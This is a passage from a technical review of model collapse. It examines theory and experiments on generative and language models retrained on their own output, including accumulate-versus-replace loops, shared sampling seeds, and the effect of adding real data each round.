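This model exaggerates how permanently a word is lost. A neural language model can produce a missing word again, because its softmax never outputs exactly zero and it shares what it learns between similar contexts. But if the samples are unaltered, the average gradient is still zero, so nothing moves the word back toward its original frequency.

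### One real sample per round

Jangjoo and colleagues studied a training loop in which each round combines M samples from the current model with m samples from an outside source. They found that even m = 1 can prevent collapse, however large M is. King's College London's press statement *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026) reports that the paper has since appeared in Physical Review Letters, and describes a single data point as preventing collapse "in all cases". This wording is easy to misread, because the loop needs an outside data point in every round. Jangjoo and colleagues are more careful in the paper, where they say that the effect depends on the model, the prior and the outside source.

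A Gaussian whose variance is known and stays fixed shows why one sample can matter. Each round averages 100 samples from the model with one real sample. On average, the new mean moves 1/101 of the way back towards μ₀. Random error meanwhile adds σ₀²/101 to the squared error. If V is the long-run average squared error, the two effects balance when

V = (100/101)² · V + σ₀²/101

which gives V ≈ 0.50 σ₀². With a million model samples instead of 100, the pull would be much weaker, but so would the random error, and V would still be about half of σ₀².

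"Avoiding collapse" here means that the parameters keep moving within a stable range instead of getting stuck or drifting away. It doesn't mean that they approach the truth. The general formula of Jangjoo and colleagues for the long-run distribution of the parameters, when there is no prior, is

probability of θ ∝ e^(−2m · KL(q ‖ θ))

where q is the outside source. For the Gaussian mean, this is a bell curve around μ₀ with variance σ₀²/(2m). One real sample a round thus gives the accuracy of averaging two real samples, no matter how long the loop runs. After 10,000 rounds it has taken in 10,000 real samples, which on their own would have given a squared error of σ₀²/10,000. The curve also centres on whatever the outside source supplies, so a biased source produces a biased model.

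The result is worse for the rare word. With one real draw added to every 100 model draws, the real draw is that word once in 100 rounds on average, and the word usually disappears again within a few rounds. It is never lost permanently, but a rough calculation suggests that it would be missing from the data in about 90% of rounds, compared with 37% if the samples were drawn entirely from human text.

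A prior can also prevent collapse. A prior is a preference for some parameter values that the fit takes into account along with the data, and common forms of regularisation have the same effect. With a prior and no outside data, Jangjoo and colleagues' formula gives a long-run distribution proportional to the square of the prior. This distribution doesn't depend on the original data, so the model keeps some variety but eventually loses everything it learned from human data. Not every prior prevents collapse. In their example with a Poisson distribution, which describes counts, the average count still falls to zero with an exponential prior alone, but adding one outside sample each round prevents this.

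These results concern models with few parameters relative to the number of samples. According to King's College London, the researchers also have evidence from restricted Boltzmann machines, a simple kind of neural network, and hope to test larger networks.

### Growing samples

A loop can also avoid collapse without any outside data if each round uses enough samples. Xu and colleagues consider a first round with n real samples and later rounds with c₁n, c₂n and so on, all from the previous model. For a Gaussian mean with known variance, the average squared error is

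(σ₀²/n) · (1 + 1/c₁ + 1/c₂ + …)

If the number of samples is the same in every round, every term is 1 and the sum grows without limit. If the number grows linearly, the sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which also grows without limit, though slowly. If it grows as t^(1+s), for any s above zero, the sum stays finite. *Context Collapse* finds a similar threshold when the loop also refits the variance. The variance vanishes if the number of samples grows linearly or more slowly, but not if it grows faster.

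Xu and colleagues count a loop as avoiding collapse if the final estimate is very likely to be close to the truth when the original real sample is large. Increasing the sample size each round preserves what the first round learned but adds no new information. A later model can still be closer to the truth than the first by chance, but they prove that in the Gaussian case the probability is always below one half. When all samples are the same size and a single mean is estimated, their formula gives a probability of 35% after one round of self-training and 6% after 99.

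The table compares these arrangements for estimating a Gaussian mean with known variance and 100 real samples in the first round. Errors are averaged over runs and given in units of σ₀².

| Data in each later round | Squared error at round 100 | Long-run squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 fresh real samples | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| The same 100 real samples | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 100 samples from the previous model | 1.00 | no limit |
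| 100 from the previous model and 1 real | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| From the previous model, growing as t^1.1 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| From the previous model, doubling each round | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Doubling does best among the self-training loops, but it would need more than 50 million samples by round 20.

Turgeman and Tirer (2026) use a stricter standard in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, under which a loop avoids collapse only if its estimates converge to the true values. They show that in a loop that keeps all earlier data, the average squared error of the estimated mean never exceeds twice that of the first fit, but it falls to zero only if new real data keep arriving fast enough.

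All these growth rates assume that the fit is right on average, or nearly so. Xu and colleagues compare two ways of estimating the mean of a Gaussian with variance 1. One averages 100 samples, and the other averages 200 and adds a constant 0.071. Both have an average squared error of 0.01 in a single round. In a closed loop, the random errors partly cancel, while the constant shifts the estimate in the same direction every round. After 100 rounds, the first method has an average squared error of 1, and the second has (100 × 0.071)² + 0.5, or about 50.

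If the bias is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, the number of samples at generation t must grow faster than t² to keep the accumulated bias bounded. If the bias does not shrink as samples are added, no amount of extra model output will prevent collapse. This may be true of errors that arise because a network can't represent its training distribution, which Seddik and colleagues distinguish from sampling error.

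## Language models trained on their own text

The equations for simple loops don't determine how quickly a neural language model deteriorates, so researchers have repeatedly trained real models on their own output. They measure the damage mostly by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A model with a perplexity of 34 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens.

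### OPT-125M on Wikipedia text

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues reported the best-known experiment in *The Curse of Recursion* (2023) and again in Nature, in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They fine-tuned OPT-125M, a much smaller relative of OPT-175B, on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. This fine-tuning (further training after pretraining) lowered the model's perplexity on such text from 115 to 34.

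They then cut the training articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. They trained the next model on these continuations, which formed a dataset of the same size as the original. That model continued the same human-written blocks, and so on for nine generations. They ran the series five times with different random seeds. In one version, each model trained for five epochs (passes through the data) without any original text. In the other, each model trained for ten epochs on data that included a random 10% of the original text.

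Perplexity rose in both versions, but only slightly when the researchers kept 10% of the original data. When they kept none, they reported "losing some performance, from 20 to 28 perplexity points". This probably means an increase of 20 to 28 points rather than a rise from 20 to 28, because the first model's perplexity was already 34. Such an increase would bring perplexity to between 54 and 62, near the top of the published plot, whose scale runs from 35 to 60.

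Schaeffer and colleagues read the same plot and object to the word "collapse". By their account, perplexity rose at first, then fell and levelled off at about 12.5% to 50% above that of the first model, which would be roughly 38 to 51 from a start of 34. Fine-tuning on real articles had lowered perplexity from 115 to 34, so the later models kept between two thirds and nine tenths of that improvement, measured in average loss. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the models' error did not grow without bound and that the models did not lose modes or tails of the real distribution. They accept that the models meet one of their eight definitions of collapse, which is producing output that the real distribution does not contain.

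The evidence for that definition comes from scoring the generated text with the first model. Later models produced more text that the first model scored as very likely, but also some that it would almost never produce. In a published example, the models continue a passage about medieval church towers. The first model writes about revival architecture, and the ninth lists jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

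The design of the experiment affects what it can show about closed loops:

- Human text enters every round, because every generation continues blocks from the original articles. This may be one reason why perplexity levelled off.
- The models did not sample at random. Shumailov and colleagues used beam search, which keeps the five most probable partial continuations at each step and returns a highly probable one at the end. This removes variety deliberately, so the martingale argument for unaltered samples does not apply. The shift towards likely text is what one would expect from beam search.
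- It is not entirely clear what the models inherited. The paper describes each training cycle as starting from a pretrained model, but it also says that the model with the best score on human validation text served as the base for later generations.

Beam search is also prone to repetition. To check whether repeated phrases caused the deterioration, the researchers penalised them, and perplexity doubled compared with the original. Repetition therefore can't be the whole explanation, but a strong penalty forces a model into unlikely wording, so the test replaces one source of error with another.

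The Nature paper concludes that indiscriminate training on model output causes "irreversible defects". Its language-model experiment supports a weaker claim, because the researchers didn't try to repair a late model by training it on human text again. They also didn't train any language model from scratch, citing the carbon emissions. The 2023 version was more cautious, reporting that fine-tuned models showed "only early signs of model collapse".

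### OLMo 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters

In *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same thing happens to larger models under training that resembles pretraining. They started with OLMo 2 models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, taken after the first and main stage of pretraining. In each of three rounds, they had the model generate one billion tokens and then trained it on them, using the OLMo developers' settings for the second stage. Each round started from the model produced by the previous round, unlike in most fine-tuning studies.

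The model generated text either from an empty prompt or from the first 3 or 64 tokens of a document in its pretraining corpus. After each round, the researchers measured the model's perplexity on that corpus and its average score on six benchmarks of knowledge, reading and common sense.

| Model and prompt | Average score: start | Round 1 | Round 3 | Perplexity: start | Round 1 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
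| 7B, no prompt | 59.9 | 59.5 | 58.6 | 11.04 | 11.34 | 11.84 |
| 7B, 3 tokens | 59.9 | 59.2 | 58.4 | 11.04 | 11.64 | 11.99 |
| 7B, 64 tokens | 59.9 | 59.8 | 59.0 | 11.04 | 11.50 | 12.01 |
| 13B, no prompt | 65.3 | 64.5 | 63.6 | 9.61 | 9.32 | 10.24 |
| 13B, 3 tokens | 65.3 | 64.6 | 63.1 | 9.61 | 9.64 | 10.07 |
| 13B, 64 tokens | 65.3 | 64.0 | 63.6 | 9.61 | 9.63 | 10.12 |

Every average fell slightly, by 0.9 to 2.2 points, after three billion tokens of self-generated text. The larger model lost at least as much as the smaller one. The 7B model with no prompt lost most on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, where it fell from 29.0 to 26.0. The researchers give no error bars, but the first round of the 7B model with no prompt appears twice, with averages of 59.5 and 59.7, so differences of a few tenths may be noise. The steady decline over three rounds in all six series is stronger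 evidence than any single figure.

Nakamura and colleagues say that perplexity stayed the same or got worse in all cases, but in their main results the perplexity of the 13B model with no prompt first improved from 9.61 to 9.32. This may not be a real improvement. When they list the same round again for a comparison, with identical benchmark scores, perplexity rises from 10.50 to 10.60. The model's starting perplexity differs by 9% between the two sets of results, more than the 7% it rose over three rounds, so perplexities are comparable only within one set.

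The study calls this outcome model collapse, and it meets the strictest of the eight definitions because loss on real text increased. But the outcome looks nothing like the text about jackrabbits. A survey, *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), cites recursive pretraining of "non-toy" models as further evidence of model collapse without distinguishing between these two outcomes.

### Looking for the cause

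Nakamura and colleagues tested several explanations, starting with the possibility that a few bad texts did the harm. They had the 7B model write three times as much text as training required, sorted the texts by the model's own perplexity and trained on only the lowest, middle or highest third. After one round, the average benchmark scores were 59.8, 59.9 and 59.5, compared with 59.5 for unfiltered text and 59.9 at the start. Filtering did not improve the model, but using the lowest or middle third seems to have prevented the small loss in benchmark scores. Perplexity was slightly worse with all three thirds than with unfiltered text. The researchers did not run a second round with filtering.

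They also measured diversity by using an embedding model to turn each text into a vector. The diversity score is one minus the average similarity between pairs of vectors. They found no consistent relationship between diversity and benchmark scores, and concluded that a lack of diversity was unlikely to be the main cause. Their data are weaker evidence against this explanation than that conclusion suggests. Diversity fell from each round to the next in all six series, for example from 0.234 to 0.218 for the 7B model with no prompt. But it fell furthest, to 0.195, with 64-token prompts, which did the least damage to the 7B model's benchmark scores. The score also measures mainly how similar whole texts are, so a corpus could lose many rare words and facts without the score changing much.

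GPT-4o compared pairs of texts, one from the model and one from the original pretraining corpus, and chose which would make better training data. When the 7B model wrote without a prompt, GPT-4o preferred its text in 11% of pairs in the first round and 1.4% in the third. With 64-token prompts, the share fell less, from 19% to 13%. The model's benchmark average meanwhile fell by about a point, so a model can apparently write poor text from an empty prompt and still answer multiple-choice questions nearly as well as before.

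Quality, diversity and performance worsened together, so these comparisons don't establish that poor quality caused the decline. Some of the numbers also look like copying errors. For the 13B model with no prompt, the percentages against the first-stage and second-stage corpora are the same to two decimals in every round. Two diversity scores for 64-token prompts are also identical for both model sizes.

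In the most useful control, the models trained on one billion tokens from the developers' corpora instead of their own text. The 7B average rose from 59.9 to 60.6 with the second-stage corpus but fell to 59.7 with the model's own text. Real data barely changed the 13B average, which stayed at 65.3 with the second-stage corpus and fell to 65.1 with more of the first-stage corpus, while the model's own text lowered it to 64.5. The difference between real data and the model's own text is clearer in perplexity, which was 10.06 and 10.22 with real data and 10.60 with the model's own text.

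A fourth control result is more likely an error in the table than a real improvement, so it should not count as evidence. The 7B model averages 66.3, above the unmodified 13B model, after training on one billion more tokens of the corpus it had already trained on. Its score on one reading benchmark rises by 19 points, and its perplexity is identical to that of the other 7B control.

The remaining gap between training on real data and training on self-generated text for one round is a little under one point, so the training settings alone did not cause the decline. Because the control lasted only one round, it does not show how the gap would grow.

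### Loops with a control in every round

*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (Gupte, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compared two series of models over five rounds of training. In one series, each model trained only on the previous model's text. The control series started from the same model and trained on a fresh portion of the Pile each round, with the same number of tokens and the same settings. By round five, the self-trained models' perplexity on human text was 2.13 times the control's for Pythia-160M (160 million parameters) and 1.46 times for Gemma-2-2B (2 billion), or 0.75 and 0.38 nats higher in average loss. Perplexity changed much less in the control series.

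This is stronger evidence of cumulative damage than the OLMo experiment, and the damage is larger. The two studies differ in models, training settings and number of rounds, so the comparison does not show that a larger model size reduces the damage.

Gupte and colleagues also studied the models' internal activity using sparse autoencoders, small networks that describe this activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. An autoencoder trained on the original Pythia model described later models less and less well. After the researchers adapted it to each new model, it could mostly reconstruct the activity again. A simple classifier that used only the few most informative features still did worse, but one that used all of them recovered. So in Pythia the information was still present but had spread over more features. The results for Gemma varied between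 layers.

*Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language — It Restructures It* (Liu, 2026) tracked how 17 features of English changed over eleven generations of a model, counting the original. Each generation produced 3,000 texts of 256 tokens and then trained on them for one epoch. In the text of GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019, connectives such as "however" and "moreover" more than doubled, hedges rose by 44% and dashes by 29%. Question marks fell by 92%, and passives and parentheses by more than half. The average depth of the grammatical trees, a standard measure of complexity, increased.

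Meanwhile, the model's perplexity on its own output fell from 41 to 13, so anyone who looked only at the training loss would think the model was improving.

Liu argues that grammatical structures disappear faster the more nested dependencies they need, and that this depth matters more than rarity. Across five models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, the rate of decline had a rank correlation of 0.54 with depth and 0.23 with rarity. In a control trained on human text, the correlation with depth was 0.04. If this is right, rarity alone does not explain which parts of language vanish first. The evidence is moderate. For GPT-2 alone the correlation is not statistically significant, and exclamation marks fell by 99% even though Liu assigns them to the shallowest level. The main experiments also sampled at a temperature of 0.9 and cut off unlikely tokens. A temperature below 1 makes probable tokens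 even more probable, which favours common phrasing from the start, but Liu reports that the pattern also holds with other sampling methods.

### The same random numbers every round

Some experiments report that models repeat a few phrases after a handful of generations, much sooner than sampling error should cause this. Liu and Han (2026), in *Break Step*, traced one such case to the software that generates the text. They ran training loops with eight models of 1 to 4 billion parameters. In each generation, the model continued 4,200 short openings from Wikipedia paragraphs, and they trained a fresh copy of the original model on 2,100 of the continuations.

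The cause is how vLLM, a program for running language models, picks each token. It draws a random number q for every token in the vocabulary and outputs the token with the highest ratio of probability to q. A seed fixes the sequence of random numbers, so if a developer sets one seed for a whole batch, every text in the batch gets the same numbers at a given position.

Suppose a token has a probability of 2% and happens to get a draw of 0.01, where the average draw is 1. Its chance of being chosen is

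e^(−0.01 · 0.98/0.02) ≈ 0.61

in every text where the model gives it 2% at that position. The next model trains on these texts and gives the token a higher probability, say 10%. With the same seed it gets the same lucky draw again, and its chance of being chosen rises to e^(−0.01 · 0.9/0.1) ≈ 0.91. Each text on its own is a correct sample from the first model, so nobody could detect the problem by testing texts one at a time.

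Liu and Han tested sharing draws within a batch separately from repeating them across generations. The table gives the proportion of four-word sequences in StableLM-2-1.6B's output that are unique.

| Seeds | Before training | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One for the batch, the same every round | 0.98 | 0.15 |
| One for the batch, new every round | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| One per text, the same every round | 1.00 | 1.00 |
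| One per text, new every round | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Only the combination causes the rapid loss, and with it seven of the eight models fell to between 0.045 and 0.38. Some of the damage stays in the model afterwards. With separate seeds, the collapsed StableLM model recovered most of its variety, but 46% of its texts still opened with the phrase that had taken over.

Even when the training loops used separate seeds, three models became incoherent within three rounds, while five drifted slowly, as theory predicts. The three incoherent models still had high diversity scores because nonsense rarely repeats, so counting unique phrases would have missed the failure. The failure did show up in the perplexity that GPT-2-large assigned to their text.

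Liu and Han also found signs of shared seeds in the released data of a peer-reviewed study that used a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Part of the published evidence for rapid collapse may therefore come from a seed setting that takes one line to fix. Shared seeds can't explain the OPT-125M result, because ordinary beam search does not use random draws. Nakamura and colleagues don't state their seeds or sampling temperature, so it is hard to tell how closely their texts followed the model's own distribution.

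### Does improvement need something from outside?

Other studies report that models improve by training on their own output. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that these successes come from "human-designed, strategic synthetic pipelines that inject external intelligence". Their evidence is indirect because they did not run such a pipeline. Plain self-training failed in their experiments, and the successful studies used more elaborate methods. Theory also supports their explanation, since exact self-imitation can at best reproduce the same model, as Zenil and colleagues note.

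In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a very simple procedure. They had pretrained models write from an empty prompt, kept about five million tokens without selecting for quality, and trained each model on its own output for 40 epochs. They used no teacher or reward, and they removed text that overlapped with the benchmarks' test questions.

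Qwen2.5-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, improved on several benchmarks. Its gains on science questions and sentence completion lasted through training. When the text was sampled at a temperature of 1.25, a gain in school mathematics appeared early and then faded. The same amount of text from a public corpus did not produce these gains in mathematics and code. Pythia-6.9B improved by about 2.5 points on the science questions and 1.5 on sentence completion. But LLaMA-3.2-1B, from Meta, gained only a little on comprehension tests, did not improve at mathematics and became clearly worse at code.

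The Qwen and Pythia results count against the strong form of Nakamura and colleagues' explanation, since nobody designed or judged the text's content, but they are compatible with a weaker form. Alemohammad and colleagues trained on a single batch of output and did not have the improved model write another, so they did not run a closed loop. They also used a learning rate of 0.000001 for Qwen, a sixtieth of the peak rate for the 7B OLMo model.

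Alemohammad and colleagues propose that self-training brings out abilities the model acquired in pretraining but does not fully show, though they say they have not demonstrated this mechanism. In support, the Qwen model improved more when trained on its own text than on text from larger and more capable models. Text from Qwen2.5-7B, a model in the same family, helped second most, more than text from the newer Qwen3-8B, and text from LLaMA often made the model worse. Qwen also improved when trained on its own text sampled at a temperature of 1, which is puzzling because the average update should start at about zero. Repeating one finite sample 40 times may matter here, because after the first few updates the model no longer matches the distribution that produced the text.

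A model can also improve on benchmarks while moving away from some human text. As Pythia-6.9B's scores improved, the number of passages of ordinary text that it could recite word for word from its training data fell from about 540 to 34, and it gave the true continuations of such passages lower probability. This may be good for privacy, but by the measure used in the loss identity, the model moved away from those passages.

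The choice of model may explain part of the disagreement. Alemohammad and colleagues cite earlier work in which even random rewards improved a Qwen mathematics model but not LLaMA or OLMo models. Nakamura and colleagues tested only OLMo, so their result may reflect how much ability training could still draw out of that model more than the effects of self-training in general.

Studies with prompts fall in between. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (2026), a model writes a solution to each of a set of programming problems, then trains on the solutions without anyone running or checking them. Alemohammad and colleagues describe the improvement as substantial. The problems come from outside the model and determine what it practises, but they don't show whether an answer is right. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) also uses no stronger teacher, though its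 method derives new pretraining text from existing data.

The source of the judgment seems to matter in repeated rounds of training, which are a harder test. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) describes loops with SantaCoder, a code model with 1.1 billion parameters, and checks the findings on three other model families. In each round, the model writes a pool of programs, a review rule selects 5,000 of them, and the model trains on these. Useful rules with fixed criteria that didn't depend on the model slowed the deterioration compared with no review. These rules had to stay the same while the model changed, but they didn't need to be intelligent or to come from a person reading the code. When the model scored its own programs, the scores shifted along with the model and could end up confirming whatever it wrote. The paper proves that, under a condition on how the model accepts its own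 output, self-review becomes equivalent to no review.

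## Keeping human data while adding model output

Most closed-loop experiments discard the original text after the first round. Developers have no reason to do this, and new model output does not erase older text from the web. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, therefore compared two kinds of loop. In a replace loop, each model trains only on its predecessor's output, while in an accumulate loop it trains on the original data plus the output of every earlier model. Error grew steadily in the replace loop, and they proved for linear regression that accumulating data keeps error below a fixed limit. Later work has mostly examined that result's assumptions.

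### Why the error stays bounded

The proof concerns linear regression. There are T data points, each with d input numbers and a label, which is a weighted sum of the inputs plus random noise of variance σ². The first model estimates the weights from the true labels. It then relabels the same inputs with its own predictions plus fresh noise, and the next model learns from these labels. After t rounds, counting the first fit to real data, the average squared prediction error (leaving out the noise that nobody can predict) is

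replace: σ²d/(T − d − 1) · t

accumulate: σ²d/(T − d − 1) · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²)

The sum in the second line never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645.

The mean of a Gaussian shows where the squares come from. Suppose every round adds a batch of the same size. After t rounds, the average of the whole collection is m, which is also the current model's mean. The next batch averages m + e, where e is random sampling error, so the new average is

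(t · m + m + e)/(t + 1) = m + e/(t + 1)

When model output is added to the existing data, each batch's error is divided by the number of batches, and its contribution to the squared error is divided by the square of that number. When each new batch replaces the earlier data, its error counts in full.

With 10 inputs, 111 data points and a noise variance of 1, the first model's error is 10/100 = 0.1. After ten rounds, replacing gives 1.0. Accumulating gives

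0.1 · (1 + 0.25 + 0.111 + 0.063 + 0.040 + 0.028 + 0.020 + 0.016 + 0.012 + 0.010) = 0.155

By then, 90% of the labels come from models, but the error is only 55% higher than at the start. Most of the increase comes from the first two batches of model output.

An accumulate loop also has a larger training set, so Gerstgrasser and colleagues include a control that matches its size. In round t, the control trains on t times as much data as the first round, all of it generated by the latest model. The table gives errors as multiples of the first model's error.

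| Training data in round t | Round 10 | Round 100 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original data again | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Latest model's output, same size | 10 | 100 | no limit |
| Latest model's output, t times the size | 2.93 | 5.19 | no limit |
| Original data and all output so far | 1.55 | 1.63 | 1.64 |

On this arithmetic, accumulation only limits the damage. Training on the original data again would do better in every round.

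*Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (Dey and Donoho, 2024) extended the limit to exponential families. The result holds for a fixed number of rounds as the number of samples per round grows.

### Language models trained on accumulated stories

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also pretrained small language models on TinyStories, 470 million tokens of very simple children's stories. In each round, they sampled a new collection of the same size from the latest model, then trained a fresh model on either that collection alone or all the data so far. The table gives the loss on the original kind of story, in nats per token.

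| Model | Round 1 | Round 4, accumulate | Round 4, replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9M parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 |
| GPT-2, 9M, temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 |
| Llama 2, 12M | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 |
| Llama 2, 42M | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 |
| Llama 2, 126M | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 |

By round 10 of the replace loop, GPT-2's loss had reached 2.91, and its perplexity had tripled from 6 to 18. At a temperature of 0.3, which strongly favours probable tokens, the loss reached 9.85. In the control with matching amounts of new output, GPT-2's loss in round 4 was 2.18. About a third of the gap between replacing and accumulating therefore came from the amount of data, and the rest came from keeping the older text.

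Accumulation lowered the loss below that of the first model, but the later models also trained for longer, so this doesn't show that the models' stories were useful. In a version with only a fifth of the stories, the first model reached a loss of 2.56 after one pass over the data and 1.99 after three. With a single pass, adding three rounds of model output lowered the loss only to 2.28, so repeating the original stories helped more than adding new ones written by a model.

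GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so the "real" data here were not written by humans, either. A fixed collection of text from outside the training loop protected the later models, regardless of who wrote the text.

Average loss on human text is also insensitive to this kind of mixing. Suppose a share q of the texts are original and an ideal learner matches the whole mixture exactly. It gives every original text at least q times its true probability, so its extra loss is at most ln(1/q) per text. If a quarter of the texts are original, that is 1.39 nats, or less than 0.003 nats per token in a 500-token text. If 1% are original, it is still less than 0.01 nats per token. A model can therefore predict human text nearly as well as before even when most of what it writes resembles the model output in its training data.

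An experiment with images of faces suggests that models can lose rare details even when human data is kept. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained variational autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it. Accumulating data slowed the rise in error but did not stop it. The faces that later models generated no longer had glasses or accessories, but the models could still reconstruct these details from photographs that contained them. Schaeffer and colleagues, who are otherwise sceptical about model collapse, also consider the loss of rare data a real threat.

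### A fixed training budget

In round 10 of an accumulate loop, the model trains on ten times as much data as the first model did. The bound relies on this growth, but compute budgets may not keep pace with it. *Collapse or Thrive?* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) therefore adds a third kind of loop, which keeps all the data but trains each model on a random sample of fixed size.

They first repeated the comparison between replacing and accumulating in three settings where Shumailov and colleagues had reported collapse, and found the same contrast. For a Gaussian whose mean and variance are both refitted, they derive the long-run averages under accumulation:

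average variance → σ₀² · sin(π/√n)/(π/√n)

average squared error of the mean → σ₀² · [1 − sin(π/√n)/(π/√n)]

When data accumulates with n = 100 samples per round, the variance settles at 98.4% of its original value on average, and the squared error of the mean settles at 0.016 σ₀² on average. With 10 samples per round, the variance still settles at 84% of its original value on average. In the replace loop, the variance of a typical run shrinks to zero.

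For language models, they fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, on about 12,500 examples from HelpSteer2, Nvidia's collection of instructions and responses. Over ten rounds, the loss on real data rose when they replaced the earlier examples with model output, but not when they kept those examples and added the output to them.

They tested the fixed budget in these settings and two more, linear regression and pretraining on TinyStories. In all five, the loss was higher than with full accumulation but lower than with replacement, and it usually levelled off. A rough calculation for the Gaussian mean shows why. Each model trains on only part of the collection, which adds sampling error, and the batch it generates carries that error forward. But each new batch makes up a smaller share of the collection than the last, so the squared error levels off at about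 2.9 times that of the first fit, compared with 1.64 times when every model trains on everything.

The main claim still holds when each model trains on a fixed amount of data, but the guarantee is weaker for anything rare. In round 100, a sample of fixed size contains on average only 1% of the original data. If a phrase occurs once in the original data and no model has reproduced it, it stays in the archive but has only a 1% chance of being in the hundredth model's training sample, so hardly any model learns it.

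### Errors that do not cancel

The sum of 1/t² applies only to random errors. If every fit also has a constant bias b, the shifts add up to

b · (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/t)

The shift is 2.9b after ten rounds and 5.2b after a hundred. This is far less than the 100b that a replace loop would reach after a hundred rounds, but accumulation no longer keeps the error bounded.

Kazdan and colleagues also studied kernel density estimation, which places a small bump over every data point. Each sample is a randomly chosen data point moved a little, so the samples are always more spread out than the data. Kazdan and colleagues note that with the simplest version of the method, the loss may diverge very slowly even under accumulation. Choosing the width of the bumps more carefully prevents this. On some datasets, accumulation gave a lower loss than the original data alone, because the samples filled gaps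 between the data points.

An alternative to accumulation is to hold the share of real data constant. Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, analysed a loop that reuses the same real data in every round but replaces the model output. They write λ for the amount of model output per unit of real data, and prove that the loop is stable if

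λ · (1 + Lε/α) < 1/2

Here, ε is the distance between the real distribution and the best model of the chosen type. α describes how sharply the fit worsens as the model moves away from that best one, and L describes how much this sharpness can change when the data change. If the model type can match the data perfectly, ε is zero and λ must be below 1/2, so model output must make up less than a third of the mixture. If Lε/α is 1, it must make up less than a fifth.

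The first model must also be close enough to the best one, because the theorem shows only that models return to the best one after small deviations. The theorem assumes unlimited samples. For finite samples, Bertrand and colleagues prove only that the models are very likely to stay near the best one, not that they approach it.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. For a Gaussian mean, the next mean is (μ₀ + λm)/(1 + λ), which is closer to μ₀ than m is for any λ. In Bertrand and colleagues' experiment with face images, training on half real and half generated data produced images of similar quality to training on real data alone, although λ was 1. For a simple word-frequency model, Seddik and colleagues conclude that developers must choose the amount of synthetic data carefully to stay close to the original distribution.

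### Repeated maximum likelihood

Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, asked whether accumulation works for a much wider class of models. In their loop, each model is the maximum likelihood estimate, the one that gives the accumulated data the highest probability. Dey and Donoho had held the number of rounds fixed, so the share of real data could not fall to zero. Barzilai and Shamir let it fall to zero and prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the parameters θ after T rounds satisfy

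distance from θ to the true parameters ≤ C · √(ln(4d/δ)/n)

where n is the number of samples per round, d is the number of parameters and C is a constant. The bound doesn't contain T. The number of rounds matters only because n must be at least a certain power of the logarithm of T, which grows very slowly.

The proof extends the argument about the Gaussian mean. Near the true parameters, each new batch moves the estimate by about 1/t times a gradient whose average is zero, so the variance added by each batch again shrinks like 1/t². The difficult part is showing that the estimate stays close enough to the true parameters for this approximation to hold.

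The theorem assumes that the model can represent the true distribution, that probabilities change smoothly with the parameters, and that every small change in the parameters near their true values noticeably changes the distribution. Barzilai and Shamir think neural networks mostly satisfy their assumptions, at least approximately. The third assumption is doubtful for large networks, because many different parameter settings can produce the same output, as in the earlier example where only the product of two parameters mattered.

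They also show that some such assumptions are necessary. In one counterexample, the real data are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The model has a parameter α, whose true value is 0. A positive α moves some probability to the interval from 2 to 3 and places part of it in a narrow spike, whose position the model can choose. The loop then goes wrong as follows:

1. The first model fits n real samples and estimates α at about 1/(2n). It is almost exactly right, but it puts about 1/(4n) of its probability between 2 and 3.
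2. When it generates n samples, there is a chance of roughly one in five that at least one of them falls there.
3. The second model can make that sample extremely probable by putting the spike on top of it. The spike becomes much narrower as α grows, so the best fit now has a large α.

The second model is badly wrong, even though its training set still contains all the real data. In this example, the model family has to be chosen to suit n, the number of samples per round. A more complicated construction removes that restriction, and its models can collapse in as few as a constant times ln ln(n + 1) rounds. For a million samples per round, ln ln(n + 1) is only about 2.6.

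Nobody would build a language model like either construction, and both depend on tiny changes in the parameters causing huge changes in the distribution. Barzilai and Shamir think a counterexample without this property is unlikely, but they still conclude that keeping the real data is not enough by itself, even for a method that learns correctly from real data alone.

### New human data in every round

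The loops described so far receive human data only once, but people continue to write. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) studies a loop that keeps all earlier data and, in every round, adds both new real data and new output from the latest model. Here α is the real share of each round's new data and is unrelated to the α in the previous examples. The paper compares the speed of learning in this loop with a baseline in which all the data are real.

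The Gaussian mean shows why this share matters. Suppose the average of the collection is wrong by D after t rounds. The real part of the next batch has no error on average, and the model's part repeats D. The new error is therefore

D · (1 − α/(t + 1))

plus random sampling error. Over many rounds, the inherited error shrinks roughly in proportion to t^(−α). If half of the new data are real, halving the error takes four times as many rounds. If only a tenth are real, it takes about a thousand times as many.

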